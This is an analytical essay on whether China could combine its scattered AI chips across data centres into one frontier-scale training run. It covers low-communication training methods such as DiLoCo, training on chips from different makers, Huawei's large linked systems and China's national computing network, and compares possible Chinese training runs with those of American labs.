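SMIC is unlikely to get a modern lithography process this decade, however much it spends. ASML cannot sell it EUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect China's own advanced machines until after 2030. Huawei is trying to work around this by stacking logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. China is well placed to try this because it has a large packaging industry and can still import most of the tools for bonding dies together. Chinese companies appear to be buying these tools. Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one of them, made 45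 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. But a stacked chip needs both dies to work, and stacking is harder for AI chips because they are much larger and hotter than phone chips. Huawei is therefore using the method in its phones first, and plans the first Ascend AI chip with stacked logic for 2030.

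## Joining scattered chips into one training system

By the end of 2026, organisations in China will probably own chips with the combined computing power of about 2.7 million H100s. But a training run can use only chips connected by a fast network, and most of China's chips are in separate buildings, have different owners and run different software. A company with 10,000 chips in Guizhou and 10,000 near Shanghai can train one model on both clusters, but this takes extra equipment and software and leaves the chips idle some of the time.

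### One training step

Training repeats one short cycle, called a step, hundreds of thousands of times. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. Each group reads a different batch of text, measures how wrong the model's predictions were, and calculates a small correction to each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model). The groups then exchange their corrections, average them and apply the same average to every copy. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that the next step can begin only after that, because otherwise the copies would drift apart.

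Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest group. If nine groups finish in 20 seconds and a tenth takes 25, the nine spend a fifth of their time waiting. A slow connection delays the run in the same way as a slow chip. A broken chip is worse, because the whole run may stop until the operators work around it. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

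Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every five minutes. In Meta's training run, which used about 16,000 chips, each chip caused an interruption only about once every six years on average. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. This is a bigger problem for China than for the United States, because China needs more chips to reach the same speed.

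The main obstacle to training across distant sites is the volume of data that the sites must exchange. Training a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 2 terabytes of corrections to those parameters per step. A line that carries 100 gigabits, or 12.5 gigabytes, a second needs 160 seconds to send them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 235,000 steps over less than two months, or around 20 seconds a step. At that pace, a site on a 100-gigabit line would compute for 20 seconds and then wait for at least 160, leaving its chips idle almost nine-tenths of the time.

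Inside a cluster, thousands of links share this load. Nvidia connects each H100 to its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes a second, 72 times the speed of the whole 100-gigabit line. The chips also need such links for traffic within each step, because a trillion-parameter model does not fit on one chip and engineers divide every copy among many. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip several consecutive layers of the model, and tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer across chips.

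Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips, needs two data exchanges per layer each time text passes forward through the model, according to *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The 96-layer model trained in that paper needs 192 exchanges per pass. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre, so over that distance the delay alone would add nearly two seconds to every pass. Chips that share a layer therefore have to be close together, but complete copies of the model can be much farther apart because they exchange data only once per training step, or less often.

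### Exchanging results less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication", which lets distant sites exchange data far less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then sends the difference between the parameters it started with and the ones it reached. The sites combine these differences into one update:

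average difference = (1 ÷ number of sites) × sum over all sites of (shared model at the start of the round − site's model at the end)

A second optimiser applies the average to the shared model. It uses momentum, so each update also moves partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This gives much better models than simple averaging. Every site then starts the next round from the new shared model.

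If H is 500, the average load on the line falls 500-fold. In the example above, each site would compute for 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) and then spend 160 seconds sending its update. Even if it needed another 160 seconds to receive the result, it would lose only about 3 per cent of its time.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and sends one piece at a time while training continues, which lowers the peak load on the line. It also rounds each value to 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the 160 seconds to 40. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated 1,000 kilometres of fibre to test how much rounding and how many lost connections such training can tolerate. Five bits per value were enough, and a site could miss 2 per cent of rounds with little harm. In the simulation, one wavelength of light carries 158 billion 5-bit values a second, so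 a trillion-parameter update would take about six seconds.

Reddy's models were tiny. The five-bit figure comes from a network with 22,000 parameters, and the largest model trained from scratch had 70 million and was still early in training. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but much larger runs had already worked with 4-bit and even 2-bit updates. China's state telecom operators also own long-distance fibres that can each carry dozens of wavelengths. A national project with access to those fibres could probably get enough bandwidth between a few large sites, though at some expense.

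Both versions of DiLoCo still make every site wait for the slowest one at the end of a round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that wait. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives the others a little extra time, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site breaks down, the rest carry on, and it rejoins later with the current model.

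The team tested the method by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year. With eight separate sites, the chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent in a conventional run that could drop its broken parts. The researchers then trained a real model with 5 billion parameters while reproducing the effects of those failures. It scored 69.8 on a set of language tests, compared with 69.7 for conventional training.

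### The cost in quality

The model tends to be slightly worse when sites train separately for longer between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small language model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next word (lower is better). With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged at every step, 35.4 at every 128 steps and 36.4 at every 512. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging at every step, so differences of a point may be noise. With both two and four machines, exchanging every 512 steps gave a worse model than exchanging at every step.

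Training also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single cluster to train an equally good model.

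By the same rule, eight equal sites would do the work of about five. If the state linked 250 equal data centres, roughly the number Strider counted across China, they would do the work of about 85. Most of the gain therefore comes from joining a few very large sites, and each small one adds less.

Google's 2026 results suggest that the penalty may be smaller than this. Douillard and his colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters across eight sites and matched conventional training. Their language scores rose by about 16 points when training compute increased roughly 100-fold. At that rate, a 1.5-fold loss of compute should lower the score by a little over one point, but the gap they found at 5 billion parameters, without any failures, was 0.3 points. Frontier models are more than a hundred times larger than these, however, and nobody has published a comparison of the two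 methods at that size.

DiLoCo also requires every site to hold a complete copy of the model, so the smallest site limits the model's size. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, a developer's account of a rival method, makes this criticism. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameters, the corrections and the optimiser's records. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need 16 terabytes, or at least 250 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips at 64 gigabytes each. In practice, a site would need several times that many to make useful progress, and many local data centres are too small.

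### The largest runs so far

Volunteers and small companies have done the largest published training runs across separately owned sites, mostly over ordinary internet connections. The table compares three of them. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Steps between exchanges | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 100 | Computing 82% of the time |
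| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 160 B200s | 30 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | Not stated | 48 A100s | Uses a different method | About 65% of the speed of a single cluster |

The second is the best documented. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Their upload speeds could be as low as 110 megabits a second, about a thousandth of the speed of the line in the earlier example. These speeds were enough because each participant sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the rest to add to later updates.

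The finished model roughly equalled Meta's LLaMA-2-70B of 2023 after training on about half as much text. It scored 67.1 to LLaMA's 65.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 to LLaMA's 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. *ImportAI 449* (2026) said that users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it looked old-fashioned in 2026.

Orion-100B is larger, but the evidence for it is thinner. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, it used 48 A100s in five American data centres and split each copy of the model among several participants. Without a token count, the run is evidence that the method is reasonably fast, but it is little evidence of the model's quality. Orion-100B may also not be the largest run, since the company 0G says its own framework, DiLoCoX, reached 107 billion parameters in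 2025.

All of these runs were very small by the standards of the leading laboratories. Covenant-72B's 160 chips were equivalent to about 400 H100s. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, the runs would catch up in five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubted that volunteer networks could gather enough chips to keep growing so fast.

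A Chinese national project would have less of that problem, because the state can order its own telecom operators to contribute. It could also join a few big data centres with dedicated fibre, as Microsoft and Google are preparing to do. Miller, who covers the data-centre industry, expects such methods to add to giant clusters but not replace them (*Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center*, 2026). That seems right for China too. Pooling distant sites would work best if each were already a large cluster.

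### Chips from different makers

China's chips come from Nvidia, Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others, and each maker has its own software. Programs for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA platform, while programs for Huawei's use CANN. To move a model from one platform to the other, engineers have to adapt or replace operators, the low-level routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices. Chips also exchange data through their makers' own libraries, NCCL for Nvidia and HCCL for Huawei. *HETHUB* (2024), a paper on an early system for clusters of mixed chips, points out that chips with different libraries cannot communicate directly.

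The chips also differ in number formats, memory and speed. An H100 can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which doubles its speed over 16-bit ones, but the Ascend 910C doesn't support that format. If the two shared a training run, engineers would have to use 16-bit numbers throughout or manage two formats at once. Even in the same format, different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently, and the errors can build up over many steps.

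Tang and colleagues, most of whom work at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built a system to overcome these differences. They used it to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, 256 from each of four types that they identify only by letter. Their software gives all four types the same programming interface and lets chips of different types send data directly into each other's memory. To check accuracy, they trained a smaller model for 300 steps on each type, and the training error stayed within 1.3 per cent of that on an Nvidia A100.

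Dividing the work evenly would have wasted much of the hardware, because the chips had different strengths. The ratings here compare each type with the A100. Throughput is the tokens per second that each chip processed when the researchers tested its type separately.

| Chip type | Rated speed (A100 = 1) | Memory | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 | 96 GB | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 | 64 GB | 143.7 |
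| C | Under 0.5 | 32 GB | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 | 32 GB | 99.5 |

Chip D has the highest rated speed, but it processed fewer tokens than A or B because it ran short of memory and had to keep moving data elsewhere. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which implies that chip D reached only 10 to 13 per cent of its rated speed. Totals in H100-equivalents can therefore badly overstate what a mixed collection of chips would achieve.

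The software assigned the early layers of the model, which need the most memory, to the chips with the most memory, and the later layers to faster chips with less. In one test with two types of chip, dividing the layers evenly instead made each training step take 26 per cent longer.

When the researchers ran all four types of chip together, the system processed 104 per cent as many tokens as the four groups had processed separately. It could exceed 100 per cent because each type could do mostly the work that suited it. But this depended on raising the batch, the amount of text in each training step, from 2 million tokens to 8 million. With a batch of 2 million, the mixed cluster reached only 77 per cent. The 104 per cent figure is probably the better guide to a frontier run, since DeepSeek V3 used batches of 63 million tokens.

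This is good evidence that Chinese engineers can make different chips work together, but the cluster was small. At the speed they achieved, it would need about four years to process the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3. The largest test in the paper combined 2,432 chips of two types. All the chips shared a fast local network, so the experiments did not test linking chips at distant sites.

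A national project could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping each site to one type of chip. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a site full of Nvidia H800s and another full of Huawei Ascends could each train with their own software and exchange only parameters. Douillard and colleagues tried this with two types of Google's chips, adding delays to widen the difference in speed. When every site had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. Without the waiting, they did useful work 100 per cent of the time, and the models were about equally good. However, Google's chips share the same software, so the experiment is only partial evidence that Nvidia and Huawei chips could be combined this way.

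### Huawei's large linked systems

Huawei compensates for slow chips mainly by connecting far more of them in a single system. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs through optical cables so that every chip can exchange data quickly with every other. Nvidia's comparable product at the time, the GB200 NVL72, linked 72 chips. At the rated speeds given earlier, Huawei's system has the computing power of about 300 H100s, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's.

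This approach suits China, which has plenty of electricity and optical equipment but lacks advanced chip factories. A larger group of tightly linked chips also gives engineers more freedom to split a model's layers across chips, which requires the fastest connections. But analysts at SemiAnalysis estimated that the CloudMatrix uses about four times as much power as the NVL72, or well over twice as much for the same amount of arithmetic. It also contains nearly 7,000 optical transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back, and each can fail.

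The next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger. It links 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets that fill about 1,000 square metres, and its rated speed equals that of about 4,100 H100s. Huawei announced it in September 2025 and planned to sell it from the last quarter of 2026. Huawei also plans to join 64 of these systems into a "SuperCluster" of more than 520,000 chips.

The supply of chips limits how many systems Huawei can build. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, enough for 39 SuperPoDs if every chip were used for them. One full SuperCluster would take more than a year and a half of production at that rate. To build one soon, the state would have to divert almost all of Huawei's best new chips from other customers.

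These systems make new Ascends easier to use but do not help with chips China already has. Owners cannot add a rack of H800s or old 910Bs to a SuperPoD. To use those chips in a shared effort, they would need the slower methods described above or a national platform that assigns separate work to each site.

### The national computing network

China's programme for connecting its data centres began as a way to make better use of land and electricity. Under "East Data, West Computing", which the government approved in 2022, companies build data centres in western and northern provinces, where power is cheap, and use them to process work from the crowded east. The government designated eight hub regions, including Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The National Unified Computing Power Network grew out of the same policy.

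In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published an action plan for connecting public computing resources. It called for common standards and identifiers by 2026, so that a platform in one province could find and describe spare capacity in another, and for a basic nationwide connection by 2028. Such standards let a customer find a suitable data centre and send it a job, but they do not make the chips in two centres work as one cluster.

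The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy from 2026 to 2030, continues the network. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the network is meant to send work to underused data centres. She sees it as a response to the export controls, since the state can do little to speed up chip research but can reduce waste in how chips are used.

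Much of that waste comes from local governments. Officials raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or whether anyone wanted the capacity. The new plan gives central planners more control over where data centres go. It also pushes companies and government agencies to use large public clouds instead of running their own small facilities. Schaefer cites a cloud utilisation rate of 28 per cent in China and about 60 per cent in the United States. The gap reflects how many organisations still keep their own servers, so it does not measure the share of AI chips that are idle.

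This idle capacity would be less useful for training than one would expect from its total. A local centre may have only a few hundred older chips with slow links between them. It can still run a hospital's image-analysis program or a city government's chatbot, and a platform that directed such customers to it would help them.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same forum that the plan also calls for computing clusters at the national hubs and for exploring "ultra-large" ones. This part of the plan may matter more for frontier training, since a few such clusters would help far more than connecting hundreds of small centres.

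In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was drafting a much bigger programme, which would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, is leading the work. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites, which would form a single connected system by 2028. Local suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology, including AI chips. The details come from unnamed people familiar with a draft, so the final budget and quotas could differ.

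The programme would be large even for China, at an average of 400 billion yuan a year. For 2024, Caijing counted about 242 billion yuan of capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, the two telecom operators and local governments, though its figures were incomplete. Domestic suppliers would provide 80 per cent of the technology, so the pace of filling the new sites would depend on how many chips Huawei and its rivals could make, as well as on money.

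If two state telecom operators ran most of the sites, the government could reserve several of them for one training run without negotiating with Alibaba or ByteDance. The operators would also control the fibre between the sites. But the draft describes a nationwide network, and pressure to give every region a share could spread the chips out again.

### The claim of 98 per cent efficiency

Chinese researchers say they have already made distant data centres work almost like one. According to a December 2025 article in *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, China has begun operating the Future Network Test Facility, an optical network with 55,000 kilometres of fibre connecting 40 cities. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) reports a claim by the project's director, Liu Yunjie, that computing centres pooled across about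 2,000 kilometres reach 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single centre. Liu listed training large AI models among the network's uses.

Gizmodo does not give the model size, number of chips or test method behind the 98 per cent figure, all of which affect what it means. It does report that the network moved 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in just under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits a second. Liu said the regular internet would have taken 699 days, but that assumes a connection of less than 10 megabits a second, far slower than the lines data centres normally use.

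A line carrying 100 gigabits a second is too slow for ordinary training of a large model across sites. If each training step takes 20 seconds, a 98 per cent efficient system can spend only about 0.4 seconds per step waiting for data. In that time the line could carry the corrections for a model with about 2.5 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need 40 terabits a second, 400 times the speed in the telescope test. The operator could supply that with about 50 of the wavelengths in Reddy's simulation, but nothing in Gizmodo's account suggests that it did.

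An efficiency of 98 per cent is easy to believe with a method such as DiLoCo. If the sites exchange results every 500 steps, a 100-gigabit line delays them by 160 seconds in every 10,000, so the efficiency is 98.4 per cent. Covenant-72B's participants reached 94.5 per cent over much worse connections. But these figures measure only the share of time the chips are busy, and don't reflect any loss in the quality of the model.

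The network's main advantage may be its reliability. It is a "deterministic" network, which sends each packet of data at a scheduled time. This helps in ordinary training, where one late packet can hold up every chip. It helps less with the methods that make long-distance training practical, because they exchange data only every few hours and tolerate a site dropping out. Liu's claim is therefore plausible for a small model, or for a large one that rarely exchanges data, but it is weak evidence that China can train a frontier model across 2,000 kilometres.

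### Which jobs suit the network

The national network is best at jobs that one site can do alone. Inference fits well because each site can hold a copy of the model and serve its own users. Adapting a small model to a company's documents, processing video and running separate scientific simulations also fit well. If one site fails, the platform sends its jobs elsewhere without interrupting work at the other sites.

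Some of the work of building a frontier model also has this form. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training system adjusts the model to favour the successful ones. Distant sites can produce the attempts and send back only text. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI predicts that much of the compute in a very large project will go to such attempts and to writing synthetic training data, both of which are easier to spread across sites than the first stage of training.

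Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, did this with more than 800 separate machines in its INTELLECT-2 run. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. They could use a version of the model that was a few steps out of date, so slow connections did little harm. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can deliver in 80 seconds. A site would need about 16 Ascend 910Bs to run the model, plus a few more for working memory, but at least 250 to train it. Many local data centres that are too small for training could therefore produce attempts.

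The first stage of training is much harder to fit into this kind of network because it needs the same large sites for months. Suppose a platform serves 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips free 80 per cent of the time. On average, the platform has 80,000 free chips. But if the centres' busy periods are independent, all 20 are free together only about 1 per cent of the time, so a conventional run that needed every centre could hardly ever proceed.

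Decoupled training could use some of that changing supply. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on four permanent sites, adding as many as twelve more when they became available. With twelve extra sites for half of the work, training took 62 per cent of the time needed with the four permanent sites alone, which is about the shortest time possible with that many sites. Conventional training took 80 per cent because it lost time whenever sites joined. Decoupled training still relied on the four permanent sites to keep the run going.

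China's platforms would need new rules as well as new software to support this. A rental network earns money by renting out chips that would otherwise sit idle between customers, and a data centre that has promised its chips to a local hospital cannot hand them over for a six-month training run. Officials would have to reserve a group of large sites in advance, compensate their owners and turn other customers away. The state would then be directing how the chips are used, even if the jobs were sent over the same national network.

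## What a single pooled project could train, compared with American labs

In his paper for CSIS, Harithas argues that the contest between the US and China depends on how much compute each can concentrate in one laboratory, that China has enough chips to equip one on the American scale, and that concentrating chips this way will fail once a single frontier model needs millions of them. He relied on projections for the end of 2025, so the 2026 figures are a fair test of all three claims.

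Harithas compares the national computing network's target of 300 exaflops with 8,840 exaflops for five American AI companies, about 30 times as much. This comparison should be set aside because it makes China look far weaker than it is. The two numbers probably use different formats. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the Chinese target in FP32, or 32-bit arithmetic. Harithas's American figure is 2.21 million H100s at 4 petaflops each. An H100 reaches that speed only with 8-bit numbers and a shortcut, seldom used in training, that skips half the multiplications. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) leaves out the shortcut, which gives 2 petaflops.

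In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 delivers only about 0.067 petaflops. By that measure, the American companies had roughly 150 exaflops, half of China's target. This comparison is no better, because the Chinese target seems to include supercomputers and ordinary data centres as well as AI chips. Comparing computing power in H100-equivalents avoids most of the problem.

### One American company and the whole of China

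OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed that the data centres it rents could draw 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the power needs of Nvidia's servers. ChinaTalk estimated that all the AI chips in China at about that time amounted to 1.8 million H100e, so a pooled Chinese project would have needed nearly all of them to match OpenAI.

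A pooled project would have needed fewer chips to match some of the other American labs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million H100e and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are less precise because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, video and cloud customers. With half of China's chips, a pooled project would have had slightly less compute than Anthropic and more than xAI. So Harithas was right that concentrating chips could have made one Chinese laboratory among the best equipped in the world.

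That was a year ago, and OpenAI's compute has since grown much faster than China's stock of chips. It roughly quadrupled in 2025, from about 400,000 H100e. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected it to quadruple again during the year, based on outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by December. That would give OpenAI almost 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, when China will have about 2.7 million on its own soil. OpenAI alone may then have more than twice as much compute as there is in all of China.

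### Horinger and Colossus 2

China is further behind in the size of its largest sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the biggest, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has 1.1 million H100e. The central estimate for the Huawei campus is about 7 per cent of that, and the top of the range is about an eighth.

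Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye worked it out mainly from the cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove. They used high-resolution satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units at each building, then estimated how much heat the units could remove. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. The four remaining buildings together had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

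Three of the four appear to be running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans have coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning. To estimate the number of chips from the power capacity, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The satellite images are good evidence of the power capacity but provide little evidence of what is in the racks, which helps to explain the wide range. The result is still plausible, because it would account for 11 per cent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold.

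Epoch AI searched China's other data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: another Huawei campus, in Wuhu, and one in Ulanqab belonging to the operator VNET. Epoch AI puts the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 at 80,000 H100e. The biggest Chinese sites are therefore about two years behind the world's largest, whose size has been doubling every seven months.

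The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the data center will have computing power equivalent to 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects the equivalent of 1.8 million for xAI's data center in early 2027. The xAI site also gets about two and a half times as much computing power from each megawatt, though Horinger's lower efficiency matters less because China has plenty of electricity.

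Harithas thought that China could match American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, and later perhaps a million. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 chips, which is within that range, but they are Nvidia Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. That gives the site about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than the roughly 890,000 H100e of all the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair to China because Colossus 2's owner shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so no developer has the whole site to itself.

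China might also have a large cluster that nobody has found. Harithas suggests it could put one in an aluminium smelter or an industrial park near a big dam, where the electricity use would not stand out. But the supply of chips limits how large such a site could be. A secret cluster as large as Colossus 2 would have needed more computing power than Huawei had sold to all its customers, and somebody would have noticed the missing chips.

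### The largest run the project could attempt

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose the project takes half of the 1.8 million H100e that were in China at the start of 2026. Each H100e has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieve 30 per cent of that and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

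900,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly a ninth of this. Informal estimates for newer models are higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, gives about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. This is a rough estimate based on how much electricity and how many chips the companies probably had. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for what is probably Mythos 5.

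In theory, a pooled project could do a training run more than three times as large as the one for Mythos 5. But 4.7 × 10²⁷ is an upper limit, and the real total would be much lower.

The project would struggle even to find 900,000 H100e of suitable chips. H20s and other inference chips would be little help. That leaves the Ascend 910Cs (about 500,000 H100e), the H800s (116,000 H100e) and more than half of the smuggled chips, which together are nearly all of China's good training chips. The 910Cs would also have to train in 16-bit arithmetic, which halves their rated speed.

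The 900,000 H100e would also be spread across eleven sites, if each were the size of Horinger. By the rule that splitting training across eight sites cuts effective compute by a factor of 1.5, eleven would cut it by a factor of about 1.6. Chip failures would take up about 12 per cent of training time, as in Google's simulation of a cluster of similar size.

| Assumption | Operations |
|---|---|
| Ceiling: 900,000 H100e for 100 days at 30% utilisation | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
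| The 910Cs train at half their rated speed | 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
| The chips are at eleven separate sites | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Failures take 12% of the time | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| *For comparison: probably Mythos 5 (informal estimate)* | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| *For comparison: Grok 4* | 0.5 × 10²⁷ |

The discounted run is still larger than the estimate for Mythos 5, though the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Google's more recent experiments suggest a smaller penalty for splitting training across sites, but 30 per cent utilisation may be too high for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and one of the four chip types that Tang and colleagues tested reached only 10 to 13 per cent utilisation.

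The project could double its training operations by running for 200 days instead of 100, but a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Epoch AI's model of the longest worthwhile training run accounts for this drawback. China's stock of chips is also growing, and using half of the 2.7 million H100e expected by the end of 2026 would raise the ceiling to 7 × 10²⁷ operations. But much of the increase would be useless for training, because half the Ascends that Huawei is making this year are 950PRs, which have slow memory.

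A smaller project would use only Horinger, Wuhu and VNET's site in Ulanqab. If each had 81,000 H100e of Ascends, a 100-day run would come to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations after the discounts for 16-bit training and separate sites, the size of Grok 4's run in 2025. This smaller project may be a better guide to what the state could arrange within a few months, since it would need the agreement of two companies instead of dozens. Chinese developers already have some experience with large domestic clusters. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

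### When one model needs millions of chips

Harithas expected frontier models to need millions of chips each by 2030, and on current trends they could need that many sooner. In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* calculated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. To match that, China would have to commit almost all the computing power it will own at the end of 2026.

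By 2028 even this would not be enough. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a model of that year will take about 2 × 10²⁸ operations to train. At 30 per cent utilisation, a 100-day run would need 3.9 million H100e, before any allowance for separate sites or weak chips. If Huawei adds about a million H100e a year, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, China might have close to 5 million by the end of 2028. The run would use most of that computing power, and after the discounts in the table, even all of it would be too little.

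A pooled project would therefore have a year or two in which it could plausibly match American training runs. That is too little time to build a new site. Epoch AI found that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the first work on the shell to full operation, so a site begun now would open around the end of 2028. The project would have to start with China's existing data centres and accept the losses from linking them.

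China could get past this limit if smuggling, imports of H200s or better chip designs added far more compute than expected. It could also find methods that need fewer operations, which Harithas considers a likely aim of Chinese research. But American companies are looking for such methods too, and they can test them on more chips.

### What the project would give up

Comparing a pooled Chinese run with Mythos 5 overstates China's relative capacity, because no American company devotes half its chips to one run for 100 days. If OpenAI had used half the chips it had at the end of 2025 for a 100-day run, at the 40 per cent utilisation used in the LessWrong estimate, it could have performed almost 6 × 10²⁷ operations, three times the discounted Chinese total. OpenAI needs its chips for experiments and for serving users, as a Chinese project would.

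Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Developers test methods on smaller models so that they don't waste a costly run on a poor method. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic made this point in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

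Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers blame weaker methods. A Chinese project that put all its chips into one training run, leaving none for experiments, could end up with a similarly disappointing model. If it instead used as much compute for experiments as for the run itself, the run would shrink to about 0.9 × 10²⁷ operations, below the estimate for Mythos 5. Pooling would recover some of that compute, since six companies are probably testing many of the same ideas separately.

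The effect on users would depend on how many spare chips there are. Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that Chinese AI services needed about 430,000 H100e in early 2026, including chips that stand idle when demand is low. A project that took half the chips in China would have left 900,000, including the H20s, so on these figures users might hardly have noticed.

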